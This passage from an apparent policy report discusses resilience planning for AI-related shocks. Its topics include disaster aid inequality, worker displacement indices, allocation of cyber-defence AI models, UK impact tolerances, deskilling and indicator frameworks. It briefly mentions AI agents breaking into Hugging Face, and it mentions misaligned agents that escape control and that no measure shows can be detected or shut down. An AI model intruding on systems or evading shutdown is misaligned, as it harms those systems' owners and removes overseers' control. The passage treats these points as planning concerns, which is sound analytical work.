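*Unbreakable* relies on a model of how losses turn into harm, whereas *Damages Done* (Howell and Elliott, 2019) followed real households. It used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families' savings, property and debts. It linked 3,408 people in the survey to records of the property damage that natural hazards caused in their home counties between 1999 and 2013. It then estimated how wealth changed as damage accumulated, holding constant each person's starting wealth, age, education, marital status,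 neighbourhood and several other factors.

On average, people in counties with more disaster damage ended up with more wealth, but Howell and Elliott found that the gains went to white residents, while other groups did worse where damage was greater. Someone who looked only at the average could miss this financial harm. The table shows Howell and Elliott's estimates of how much wealth otherwise similar people gained or lost over the period.

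| Group | County with $100,000 of damage | County with $10 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| White | +$26,000 | +$126,000 |
| Black | +$19,000 | −$27,000 |
| Latino | +$72,000 | −$29,000 |
| Other, mostly Asian | +$21,000 | −$10,000 |

Homeowners also moved further ahead of renters, and people with more schooling moved further ahead of people with less. Each difference remained when the model included all three factors.

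Adding insurance premiums to the model barely changed the pattern, so insurance does not appear to explain it. Public aid was associated with a wider gap. Among counties with the same amount of damage, white residents gained $55,000 more where FEMA had spent $900 million than where it had spent $1,000, while Black residents gained $82,000 less.

Howell and Elliott conclude that giving equal aid to unequal people can increase the inequality between them, though not that the aid is unnecessary. Their explanation is that aid is mainly designed to restore property. A homeowner may get a repair grant, a cheap loan and an insurance payment. A renter has no house to restore but may lose her job, have to move, or pay higher rent because fewer homes are left.

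The study can't show that this happened to any particular household. It measures damage and aid by county, so it includes people whose own homes were untouched and doesn't record who received the money. It uses insurance premiums because the survey doesn't record payouts. The published results are for women, one per household, though the results for men were similar. The table also compares the two ends of a very wide range of damage. There could be other explanations, for example that rising property values increase both a county's recorded damages and its homeowners' wealth, despite the controls in the model.

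By contrast, a 2018 review by Gallagher, Hartley and Rohlin, quoted in the Hurricane Harvey slides *Let the Rich Be Flooded*, concluded that the average net financial impact of a large disaster is modest and brief, even for the worst-hit victims. The two findings could both be right, because an average stays near zero when some people gain about as much as others lose.

AI planners should check what a support scheme restores. A scheme that replaces a share of lost wages pays the most to people who earned the most, and nothing to people who had not yet found work.

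### Workers with little to fall back on

Most forecasts of displacement start with exposure, which is roughly the share of a job's tasks that AI could help with or perform. Exposure alone is a poor guide to who needs protection, since a well-paid web designer with savings and a secretary without them may be equally exposed. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combined exposure with an index of how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. They built the index in three steps:

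1. For each of 356 occupations, they measured four things: the typical worker's accessible savings after unsecured debts, how similar the occupation's skills are to those that other jobs need, how dense the labour markets are where its workers live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. Similarity to growing occupations counts for more.
2. They put all four on a common scale, on which a large share of older workers lowers the score.
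3. They averaged the four with equal weights and ranked the occupations from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 means that the average worker in the occupation has a higher capacity to adapt than 75 per cent of American workers.

The occupations cover 95.9 per cent of the workforce. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Web designers, marketing managers and financial analysts score close to 1. But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce studied, are in occupations that rank in the top quarter for exposure and the bottom quarter for capacity.

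General office clerks (2.5 million) and secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million, not counting legal, medical and executive ones) make up more than two-thirds of this group. Medical secretaries add 831,000. According to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026), which Manning and Aguirre wrote with Mark Muro and Shriya Methkupally for the Brookings Institution, 86 per cent of the 6.1 million are women. These workers make up the largest shares of the workforce in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. Their shares are below average in San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle.

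A planner who went by exposure alone might spend a retraining budget on people who would have managed without it. The index helps to avoid that, but Manning and Aguirre stress that it does not predict who will lose a job. An occupation's average also hides differences between its members, such as between a secretary with a year's savings and one with none. The equal weights were chosen for simplicity. The evidence behind the index comes from past job losses, and if AI took over the same skills in many occupations at once, skills that look easy to transfer today might be worth little in any of them.

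The index is also of limited help for people just starting work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented it.

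The 19 per cent figure compares employment in exposed and less-exposed jobs. It does not count people who lost their jobs. In an invented example, employment in less-exposed jobs grows from 100 to 110 while employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 89. The gap is then 19 per cent, although employment in exposed jobs fell by only 11 per cent. A gap of this kind does not by itself prove that AI is the cause.

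These findings are compatible with the index because the researchers asked different questions. Manning and Aguirre asked who would find it hardest to recover from losing a job, and in the main version of their index they treat older age as the disadvantage because the evidence on older workers is firmer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in employment. A graduate who can't find work has not lost a job but may be worse off for years. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which people who entered the labour market during a recession earned less long afterwards.

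Planners therefore have to define G carefully. "Workers who lose their jobs to AI" includes the secretary but not the graduate. "People whose chances of work AI has reduced" includes both, but officials would find it much harder to check who qualifies.

### Who gets cyber defence first

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by Anthropic's account could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and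 gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company acknowledged that the first group had not represented power, water, healthcare and some other industries well.

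In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidies for cyber defence, for use over six months. These subsidies put more weight on need. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* gives priority to organisations with few resources, first in the United States and then in partner countries.

The argument for starting with major software makers is that one repair can protect many people. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Once the maintainers fixed it, every organisation using OpenBSD could install the repair, including those Anthropic had never heard of. A small clinic may gain more from a repair to software it already uses than from a powerful tool that nobody there has time to learn.

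Restricting access also keeps the model from attackers. Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, so defenders had a limited head start. On this view, choosing partners more fairly but more slowly could have left everyone less safe.

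The opposing argument concerns the organisations without access. Anthropic itself thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Those still waiting for access face the same attackers as those that already have it. A published repair can put them at more risk for a while, because an attacker can study it to find the flaw and then look for machines that nobody has updated. Large companies with full-time security teams are likely to update sooner than small ones.

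The number of people affected is also an incomplete measure of harm. Suppose a team can secure only one of two systems. One is a card payment network with 100 million users, where an attack would stop payments for an hour. The other is a water utility with 20,000 customers, where an attack would cut off safe water for a week (168 hours). The first attack would cause 100 million person-hours of lost service, and the second would cause 20,000 × 168 = 3.36 million. The team should secure the payment network unless an hour without safe water is at least about 30 times as bad as an hour without card payments, which many people would say it is.

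OpenAI's rule partly answers this objection but raises the question of who pays. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI bears the cost of supplying them and may gain customers who stay when the subsidy ends. The utility must find staff to check the tools' findings and make the repairs, which can be the larger burden. In May, after its partners and its own staff had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, Anthropic said that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and fix them. A utility with one part-time technician could receive a list of 300 flaws and fix only ten.

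The two rules can work together. Software makers can repair what everybody uses, while subsidies pay for people to install the repairs where money is short. Some of Anthropic's later choices fit this approach. Its June expansion brought in more providers of essential services, and on 6 October it opened a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply. An organisation with no security team still depends on somebody else to apply on its behalf.

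### Who sets the order

In both programmes, the company that built the model also chose who would get it first. Anthropic says discussions with the software industry and governments informed its expansion. Cyber Daily reports that OpenAI has held a series of meetings with utilities, local governments and community banks. The people who drink the water or keep their savings in the bank have had a much less direct part in these discussions, if any, than the organisations that run the services. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from public and private organisations, might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind.

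The best reason to involve the people affected is that setting priorities requires judgments that technical knowledge can't settle. An engineer can estimate how long an attack would cut off the water, but has no special authority to say how many hours without card payments are as bad as one hour without water, or how much more a loss matters to a poor household than to a rich one. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* notes that attitudes to risk differ between communities, and recommends developing assessments of resilience to AI within representative governance structures where possible.

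The people affected may also know things that planners do not. Renters could have told an aid agency that repairing houses would not help them with higher rents. Office clerks know whether a retraining course is held when they have to look after their children.

Consultation does not by itself change who decides. In 2025 a commission set up to advise OpenAI on its charitable work held listening sessions. According to OpenAI's *$50 million fund to build with communities*, more than 500 non-profits and community experts contributed, representing over seven million Americans. The commission recommended putting more resources into the non-profit and consulting communities extensively about how AI affects them. OpenAI responded with a $50 million fund, so the sessions had some effect. But Fortune (2026) reports that the commission's guidance was not binding, so OpenAI still made the decision and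 could have ignored the advice. It is also hard to know how well the contributors spoke for seven million people, many of whom may never have heard of the sessions.

Involving people more deeply may cost less than one might expect. If a water utility paid 40 randomly chosen customers $25 an hour to meet for three evenings of three hours each, it would spend 40 × 9 × $25 = $9,000. Doing the same at 1,000 utilities would cost $9 million, less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's commitment. Organisers, interpreters and childcare would add to this, possibly several times over. Without pay and childcare, the meetings would attract people with free evenings, who may not be the ones with most at stake.

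Delay and lack of expertise are more serious drawbacks of consultation. If defenders have a head start of six to 12 months, a four-month consultation uses up a third to two-thirds of it. Most customers cannot judge which of two flaws an attacker is more likely to exploit, and explaining the choice to them in public could help the attacker. Customers may also underrate a threat they have never experienced. The evidence that participation leads to better protection is thin. The regional case studies by Lebel and colleagues offer only tentative support for it.

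These problems arise mainly when people are consulted during an emergency, so it helps to identify which judgments can be made earlier. A panel of residents could decide that water comes before card payments, that homes with medical equipment come before offices, and that nobody should go without either service for more than a stated time. Security staff would then use those priorities to choose which flaws to fix first, and could keep the details secret until the repairs were in place. Afterwards they would show the panel whom they had protected, whom they had left waiting and why. If the same neighbourhoods kept coming last, the panel could change the order before the next attack.

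## Setting the threshold, the time span and the scale

Suppose a bank claims that its card payments will survive a cyberattack, for the benefit of its customers. An attack comes, a third of payments fail, and service is back to normal the next morning. The bank's managers think the claim held because payments recovered, but a shopkeeper who lost an evening's sales thinks it failed. They agree on the facts but can't settle their argument, because the bank didn't specify how far payments may drop or for how long. It also didn't specify whether the claim covers an attack in ten years' time, or one that hits every bank at once.

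### Two outages with the same loss

Earthquake researchers have a way to combine the depth and length of a failure in one number. Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, proposed a measure of resilience loss. Let *Q*(*t*) be the level of function at time *t*, as a percentage of full function. If the disturbance strikes at time *t*₀ and function returns to 100 per cent at *t*₁, then

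resilience loss = ∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁

On a graph, this is the area between full function and what the system delivered. A smaller area is better. Because the measure depends on how quickly function returns, it is closer to engineering resilience than to Holling's sense of the word.

Suppose an attack cuts service A to 60 per cent of its normal level, and A then recovers steadily over 10 hours. The same attack cuts service B only to 80 per cent, but B takes 20 hours to recover. Both areas are triangles:

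- Service A: ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 percentage-point hours
- Service B: ½ × 20 × 20 = 200 percentage-point hours

The two services have equal losses, but which one does worse depends on the threshold. A gains 4 percentage points an hour, so it spends (70 − 60) ÷ 4 = 2.5 hours below 70 per cent, while B never falls that far. With a threshold of 90 per cent, A spends 7.5 hours below it and B spends 10, so B does worse.

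The right threshold depends on what people use the service for. An emergency telephone line at 70 per cent of capacity might still answer every urgent call if it can keep other callers waiting. A payroll service at 90 per cent could leave one worker in ten without wages.

The threshold also needs a limit on how long performance may stay below it. "Never below 70 per cent" and "not below 70 per cent for more than three hours" are different claims, and only the second is true of service A. This limit, usually in hours or days, is separate from T in the template, which is the period the whole claim covers and may run to years.

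A threshold also lets a planner find that an improvement is not enough. Chang and Shinozuka (2004) compared two ways of strengthening the water system of Memphis, Tennessee, against earthquakes. They judged the expected losses against goals for how well the community should fare in an earthquake. Only one option made the community more resilient, and even that one did not make it resilient enough. They could not have shown that both options were inadequate without the goals, only which one was better.

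### How British finance sets a threshold

Banks and insurers in Britain have had to set thresholds of this kind since March 2022, and they had until March 2025 to show that they could meet them. They answer to two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA, is part of the Bank of England and is mainly concerned with whether firms and the financial system stay sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks after customers and the integrity of markets. The rules have five steps:

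1. Name the important business services. Each must deliver something specific to an identifiable user outside the firm. "Mortgages" is too broad because it covers many services, and a firm's own payroll doesn't qualify because it is internal.
2. Set an impact tolerance for each service, which is the most disruption that would be tolerable. It must include a length of time. It can also include another measure, such as a share of normal capacity.
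3. Map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs, including those that outside suppliers provide.
4. Test whether the service could stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.
5. Write a self-assessment for the board to approve, and fix the weaknesses.

To set a tolerance, a firm can ask what harm would follow if a service were unavailable for a day. If the harm is tolerable, it considers two days, then three. If it concludes that five days would endanger the country's financial stability, it has to set a tolerance shorter than five days. The firm should ignore the outage's cause and likelihood, and the tolerance has to hold at the busiest times as well as on an ordinary day.

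The threshold depends on whose harm the firm counts. The PRA gives the example of a firm that holds securities for smaller investment companies. After six hours of disruption, its customers may be unable to settle their trades. After eight hours, the damage to its reputation may threaten the firm itself. If the firm considered only its own survival, it would set the threshold at eight hours instead of six. A planner who sets a threshold before deciding who the beneficiaries are may therefore choose them unintentionally.

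A service can also breach its tolerance while it is still running. A bank that shows customers the wrong balances is providing a service, but the PRA does not count that service as within tolerance, because the data lack integrity. Where a firm can't trust its data, keeping a service running may do more harm than suspending it. A bank's AI system for approving loans could breach its tolerance in the same way. If an attacker corrupted its data, the system might still answer every application within seconds, and so meet a threshold based only on speed.

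The PRA also wants firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to fail. A firm can make a scenario harder by removing more of the things a service depends on, or removing one for longer. Suppose a bank's payments team can cope for six hours without its AI fraud checks but not for 12. The bank then knows roughly what size of disturbance, *m*, it can claim to withstand. Its board has to decide whether that is good enough and be ready to explain why.

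Impact tolerances leave out how often disruptions happen. A bank with a four-hour tolerance could have a three-and-a-half-hour outage every week without breaching it, although its customers would lose 182 hours of service a year. Adding up the resilience loss over the year would reveal the problem, which is a reason to use both measures.

### What firms did with the rules

A year after the 2025 deadline, the FCA reviewed firms' self-assessments and reported positive findings overall in *Operational resilience* (2026). Firms had invested in protected backups and standby data centres, and some had run tests jointly with their suppliers. But many would still find it hard to stay within their tolerances during a severe cyberattack or a significant outage at a supplier. The FCA gave examples of both, citing recent outages at the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare,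 and cyberattacks on the carmaker Jaguar and the retailers M&S and the Co-op.

Covington's *UK operational resilience rules FCA's findings one year on* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the weaknesses in more detail. Some firms did not make clear when a disruption would harm customers, as distinct from markets. Others concentrated on their computers when they mapped what a service needed, though the FCA was particularly worried about suppliers being left off the maps. Some had never tested their communication plans.

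The most revealing weakness was that some firms claimed they could recover from any scenario, with no evidence that they had tested this sufficiently. The FCA questioned whether their boards had enough assurance to approve this claim. In the template's terms, these firms had set no upper limit on *m*. A firm that has never failed a test may be very resilient, or it may have run only easy tests.

The evidence for the rules is limited. The FCA judged documents that firms had written about themselves, and the published findings do not include how many firms had each weakness. The findings show that a whole industry can put thresholds in writing, and where firms tend to go wrong. Finding out whether the rules have reduced the harm customers suffer from outages would require a comparison of actual disruptions.

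### Proposals to test for AI

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests specifically for AI and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI (Claims Journal, *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*, 2026). The committee found that neither regulator ran cyber or market stress tests specific to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). It also complained that the Treasury had not yet brought any major AI or cloud provider under a 2024 regime for suppliers that the financial system depends on.

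The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability disputed the criticism in April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, pointed out that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole system, had discussed the value of stress tests and scenario analysis for AI in April 2025. She described three pieces of work:

- The Bank was analysing how investment in AI and its adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover a broad range of outcomes.
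- It was working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests. An industry group that it co-chairs had already published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology.
- With foreign counterparts, it was developing simulations to learn when AI trading agents might "herd", meaning that they all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse.

She did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test. This may be reasonable, because "AI stress test" could refer to several tests that need different thresholds. An impact tolerance suits a cyberattack or the failure of an AI supplier, since both can interrupt a service for hours. It works badly for herding, because every trade could go through on time while AI agents all sold the same shares and the price collapsed. A test for herding would need a threshold for how well the market serves investors, such as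 how far prices may fall in an hour before ordinary savers can't sell at a reasonable price.

The committee's recommendation was about market shocks, so adding AI attackers to cyber tests meets only part of it. The simulations of herding are closer to what the committee asked for, but Breeden presented them as research into how trading agents behave. A regulator could use the results to design a test that firms might fail.

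By July, the Bank thought AI was changing which scenarios firms should prepare for. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, wrote that AI was likely to make cyberattacks faster, more complex and easier to carry out on a large scale, which "raises the bar" for a severe but plausible scenario. A bank that passed its tests in 2025 could therefore fall short in 2026 without having become any weaker. AI could also cause disruption without being used in an attack, because it finds so many software flaws that firms must fix them faster and more often, which increases the risk of mistakes and outages.

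Bailey also cautioned that success in test environments did not show that AI models could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world. He wrote on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The intrusion shows how soon a judgment of plausibility may need review, though one case at a technology company doesn't prove him wrong about banks. A claim that uses the phrase "severe but plausible" should list the scenarios and give the date of their last review.

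### One bank or all of them

A threshold that suits one organisation may be wrong for a country. Suppose ten banks each set a tolerance of 24 hours for card outages. If one bank's cards stop working for 20 hours, many of its customers can use cash or another bank's card. If all ten banks' cards stop working for the same 20 hours, hardly anybody in the country can pay by card, even though every bank has stayed within its tolerance.

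A regulator who cares about payments across the country therefore needs a second threshold at that scale, such as "at least half of all card payments go through within four hours". Bailey expected the Bank's system-wide cyber tests to put more weight on disruptions that hit many firms at once or spread through shared technology suppliers. The Bank was also considering whether some critical services should have a "stand-in facility" to deliver a minimum level of service while the usual systems were down.

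A shared facility of this kind would raise another question of scale, which Carpenter and colleagues illustrate with drought. When drought hits a farming region, the state often sends help, so the region survives only with a subsidy from outside. If many regions need help at the same time, the state's own resilience may be in doubt. The sheep country of New South Wales depended on imported finance from the start, and later on outside help during droughts. Carpenter and colleagues doubt that a lasting wool industry could have developed there without this support.

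As with households that depend on a basic income, the claim should list the outside help and its limits. "This region can survive a two-year drought" might be true only if the state pays and no more than three other regions need money in the same year. Similarly, the operator of a shared payment facility could claim that the facility keeps basic payments running for up to three banks at a time.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that a community's resilience at its own scale has been tested only when the community was cut off from others. Ukara Island in East Africa, isolated by the slave trade, developed self-sufficient, labour-intensive farming that lasted until the trade ended. Nobody would choose to isolate a whole community as a test, but an organisation that relies on an outside AI service can run a much milder version by switching the service off for an afternoon.

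### Gains now, losses later

A society can also become more resilient in one period in ways that make it less resilient in the next. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of iron axes, which probably helped early farming societies persist by letting people clear more forest and grow more food. Once people had cleared too much forest, leaving fields fallow no longer kept the soil fertile. Whether someone judged the axes a success or a mistake might therefore have depended on whether they studied the society for 20 years or 200.

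The time span can also determine who counts as a beneficiary. In the sheep country, farmers could remove their animals and wait for the shrubs to grow old and die, after which grass could return and occasional fires could keep new shrubs down. Recovery takes so long that the farmers who pay for it would not profit. A planner considering only the next ten years would advise them against it, and later farmers would be left with the shrubs.

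Reliance on AI can involve a similar trade. Take an invented insurer that uses an AI system to handle urgent claims. While the system works, the insurer handles 100 per cent of them on time. If it stops, staff take over by hand and can at first manage 90 per cent. Suppose that for lack of practice they lose 5 percentage points of this capacity each year. After *t* years, an outage would cut the insurer's function to

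90 − 5*t* per cent

With a threshold of 70 per cent, the insurer can withstand an outage during the first four years but not later, so a claim that it is resilient holds over three years but not over six. The resilience loss from a ten-hour outage triples, from 10 × 10 = 100 percentage-point hours at the start to 30 × 10 = 300 after four years. None of this appears in the insurer's daily figures, which stay at 100 per cent as long as the AI system works.

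Skill is the slow variable here, as soil phosphorus was for the lake. It can decline even if the number of radiologists in the region with the 12 hospitals stays the same.

There is some evidence that this happens to experienced professionals. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had started using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

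The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had become less attentive when they worked without help. This matters for planning because a reminder might restore attention quickly, whereas lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Three months is too short to tell whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse, so the insurer's steady loss of 5 points a year is only an assumption.

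Even a real loss of skill doesn't prove that the hospitals should give up AI. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 34 per cent of examinations when they have AI, an invented figure, and in 22.4 per cent when they have to work without it. If *p* is the share of examinations with AI, they find more than they originally did when

34*p* + 22.4 × (1 − *p*) > 28.4

This holds if AI is available for more than about 52 per cent of examinations, and most hospitals would expect much higher availability. Patients would gain on average, but a hospital that had promised a detection rate of at least 25 per cent during any outage would break its promise.

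Some skills may not be worth keeping. The insurer could reasonably let the manual skill go if it had two AI suppliers that were unlikely to fail together, or if a delay of a few days did its customers no harm. It would then have to change its resilience claim, because it would be relying on the second supplier or on its customers' ability to wait. However, staff who can no longer do the work may be less able to notice when the AI system does it badly, which matters even if the system never stops.

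An insurer that wants to keep the skill should choose a T long enough for the decline to matter and repeat the same test within it. The FCA already expects firms to assess every year whether they can stay within their tolerances. If the insurer switched off its AI system for one afternoon a year, starting when it adopted the system, its staff would score 90, 85, 80 and 75 per cent in the first four tests. They would pass all four, but by the third the managers could see that they had about two years left to give people more practice.

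## Choosing evidence that the claim is true

An insurer can test its resilience directly by switching off its AI system for an afternoon. A government that claims its country could withstand AI-assisted attacks can't run such a test on the whole country, so it has to rely on indicators, on exercises and stress tests of particular parts, and on records of similar events.

The 12 hospitals in the earlier example rely on one AI service to read scans. The health board might claim that the hospitals could read every urgent scan for three days without it.

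| Evidence | What the board could use | Main strength | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | The number of radiologists, and the hours each spends reading scans without AI | Cheap enough to repeat every year, so it can reveal a slow decline | The numbers may have little to do with what happens in an outage |
| Exercises and stress tests | Switching the service off for one Saturday | Can expose a missing password or phone number that nobody thought to count | One quiet Saturday is easier than three busy weekdays |
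| Records of similar events | What other hospitals did when their software failed | Real pressure and real mistakes | The other hospitals, or the failure, may have been different |

Records of disruptions can be useful even if they don't involve AI. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the American security company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide computer outage. According to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, it severely disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications, with losses of more than A$1 billion. A hospital that lost its AI service would face the same kind of disturbance, an outage in software that somebody else controls. Records of the CrowdStrike outage could help the hospital prepare for that, but they would help much less with preparing for an intruder who alters patients' scans.

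Passing an exercise is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the hospitals would fail in a share *f* of outages, their chance of passing *n* exercises in a row is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the failure rate *f* were 26 per cent, the hospitals would still pass ten exercises in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence, they would need to pass 59 in a row, and even then the exercises would have to resemble real outages. No health board will run that many, and a board would learn more from a few exercises that get harder until the hospitals fail, which is what British regulators ask of banks.

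### An indicator has to move with resilience

Carpenter and colleagues recommend choosing indicators that change monotonically with resilience. When such an indicator goes up, resilience either always goes up or always goes down.

Soil phosphorus passes this test, because adding more never makes a lake safer. Carpenter and colleagues also suggest livestock density and the area of land under construction, both of which rise as the resilience of clear water falls.

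To test an indicator, a planner can complete the sentence "If this number rises, the system can withstand a larger disturbance because ..." and then look for a case in which the number rises but the system can withstand less. The number of software flaws that a water company repairs each month fails this test. It could rise because engineers are working faster, which makes the company safer, or because new software contains more flaws, which makes it less safe.

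The rule covers the direction of change but not how close the system is to failing. If the region needs 12 radiologists during an outage, a fall from 20 to 13 leaves the board's claim true, but losing two more makes it false. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a system can be extremely resilient at one value of a slow variable and lose its resilience quickly after a slight change. The board therefore needs to know the threshold as well as the direction of change.

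An indicator can also stop being useful. In the sheep country of New South Wales, shrub cover was a good indicator as long as the aim was to produce wool. Goats eat only the palatable shrubs, so without fire the others tend to take over. For a goat farmer, a better indicator may be the share of shrubs that goats won't eat. Carpenter and colleagues advise spending part of a monitoring budget on indicators that are likely to stay relevant and the rest on looking for new ones. AI planners may need to look for new indicators more than most. For example, the share of bank staff who can recognise a cloned voice will be useless as an indicator if cloned voices become good enough to fool everybody.

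### A framework for AI, tried on Australia

Researchers who were then at the University of Oxford, the software companies GitHub and Microsoft, and Britain's AI Security Institute designed the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* to apply indicators to AI. They borrowed the approach from disaster research, where planners also have to assess places that have little or no record of the shock in question. The framework has three groups of indicators:

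- Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poor health or heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity is what a society can use to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as emergency crews and stocks of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity consists of policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium to long term, such as security standards and training for future specialists.

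Each group has a column for cyberattacks and another for chemical and biological attacks. The designers tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Some of their results are below.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 97.1 per cent of people use the internet; 30.5 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees reported attacks, against an average of 19.5 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6; infant mortality of 3.2 per 1,000 births, against 4.0 |
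| Coping capacity | 1.8 million software developers on GitHub, the 19th-highest number in the world; a national response centre open day and night | Full marks for real-time disease surveillance; two of six Queensland hospitals had held relevant training in the past year |
| Adaptive capacity | Top tier in a global cybersecurity ranking; 15 per cent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 | A national health plan for such attacks; no duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

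The two cyber entries for adaptive capacity show that the choice of indicator can change the conclusion. One is a ranking that describes Australia as a role model, while the other shows that 85 per cent of government bodies fell short of the required practices. The second is better evidence of whether public services would survive an attack because it concerns what the bodies running those services do.

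The number of developers on GitHub is a weak indicator. It is used as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, but most developers do other work, and a country with more developers may also have more software to defend. Another entry is a B minus, apparently given by the AI model Claude, for how well Australia's chemical and biological defences meet a NATO standard. The designers describe their choice of indicators as provisional and the framework as a preliminary input to planning.

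They say the main practical difficulty was the lack of a baseline. They had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor collected comparable data on other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only relative position. They therefore gave no overall score and concluded that Australia may have room to improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, its screening and training for chemical and biological threats, its government security practices, and its cyber workforce.

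A complete resilience claim provides the missing baseline. Suppose a city of 200,000 people has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000, or 500 beds, and 90 per cent are full on an ordinary day, leaving 50 free. Whatever the OECD average is, 50 beds are enough if the claim covers an attack in which 40 people need a bed, but far too few if it covers one in which 300 do.

The framework also leaves out loss of control. Its designers considered a category for AI systems that act autonomously and escape human control, but judged that the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity "remain underdeveloped". They also left dependence on AI and the loss of human skill for later work. They instead tested Australia's capacity to deal with misuse. Some of the cyber indicators, such as how quickly organisations install security patches, should also apply to intrusion by misaligned agents, since the same patch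 stops both human attackers and agents. But a government could do well on every indicator without showing that anyone could detect such agents or shut them down.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

Most entries in Australia's chemical and biological column draw on the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The first edition, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first. COVID-19 began to spread within months, which tested the index unusually soon after its release.

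In early tests, preparedness scores were poor predictors of COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared two measures of preparedness with deaths per million up to July 2020. The measures correlated strongly with each other (0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but much less with deaths (0.31 and 0.37). So agreement between two indices doesn't show that either predicts what people care about. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for OECD countries.

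Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship between index scores and death rates in Britain and the major countries of the European Union changed during the pandemic. Early on, countries with higher scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had lower death rates (−0.55). Someone who tested the index only once, early in the pandemic, would have been wrong about how the whole period would turn out.

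The early studies also relied on death counts that some countries recorded more completely than others. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one has good laboratories and records 900 of them, while the other records 300. The better-prepared country then appears to have three times the death rate. Age can distort the comparison too, because COVID-19 was much deadlier for old people, and a country with an older population would lose more people even if it responded equally well.

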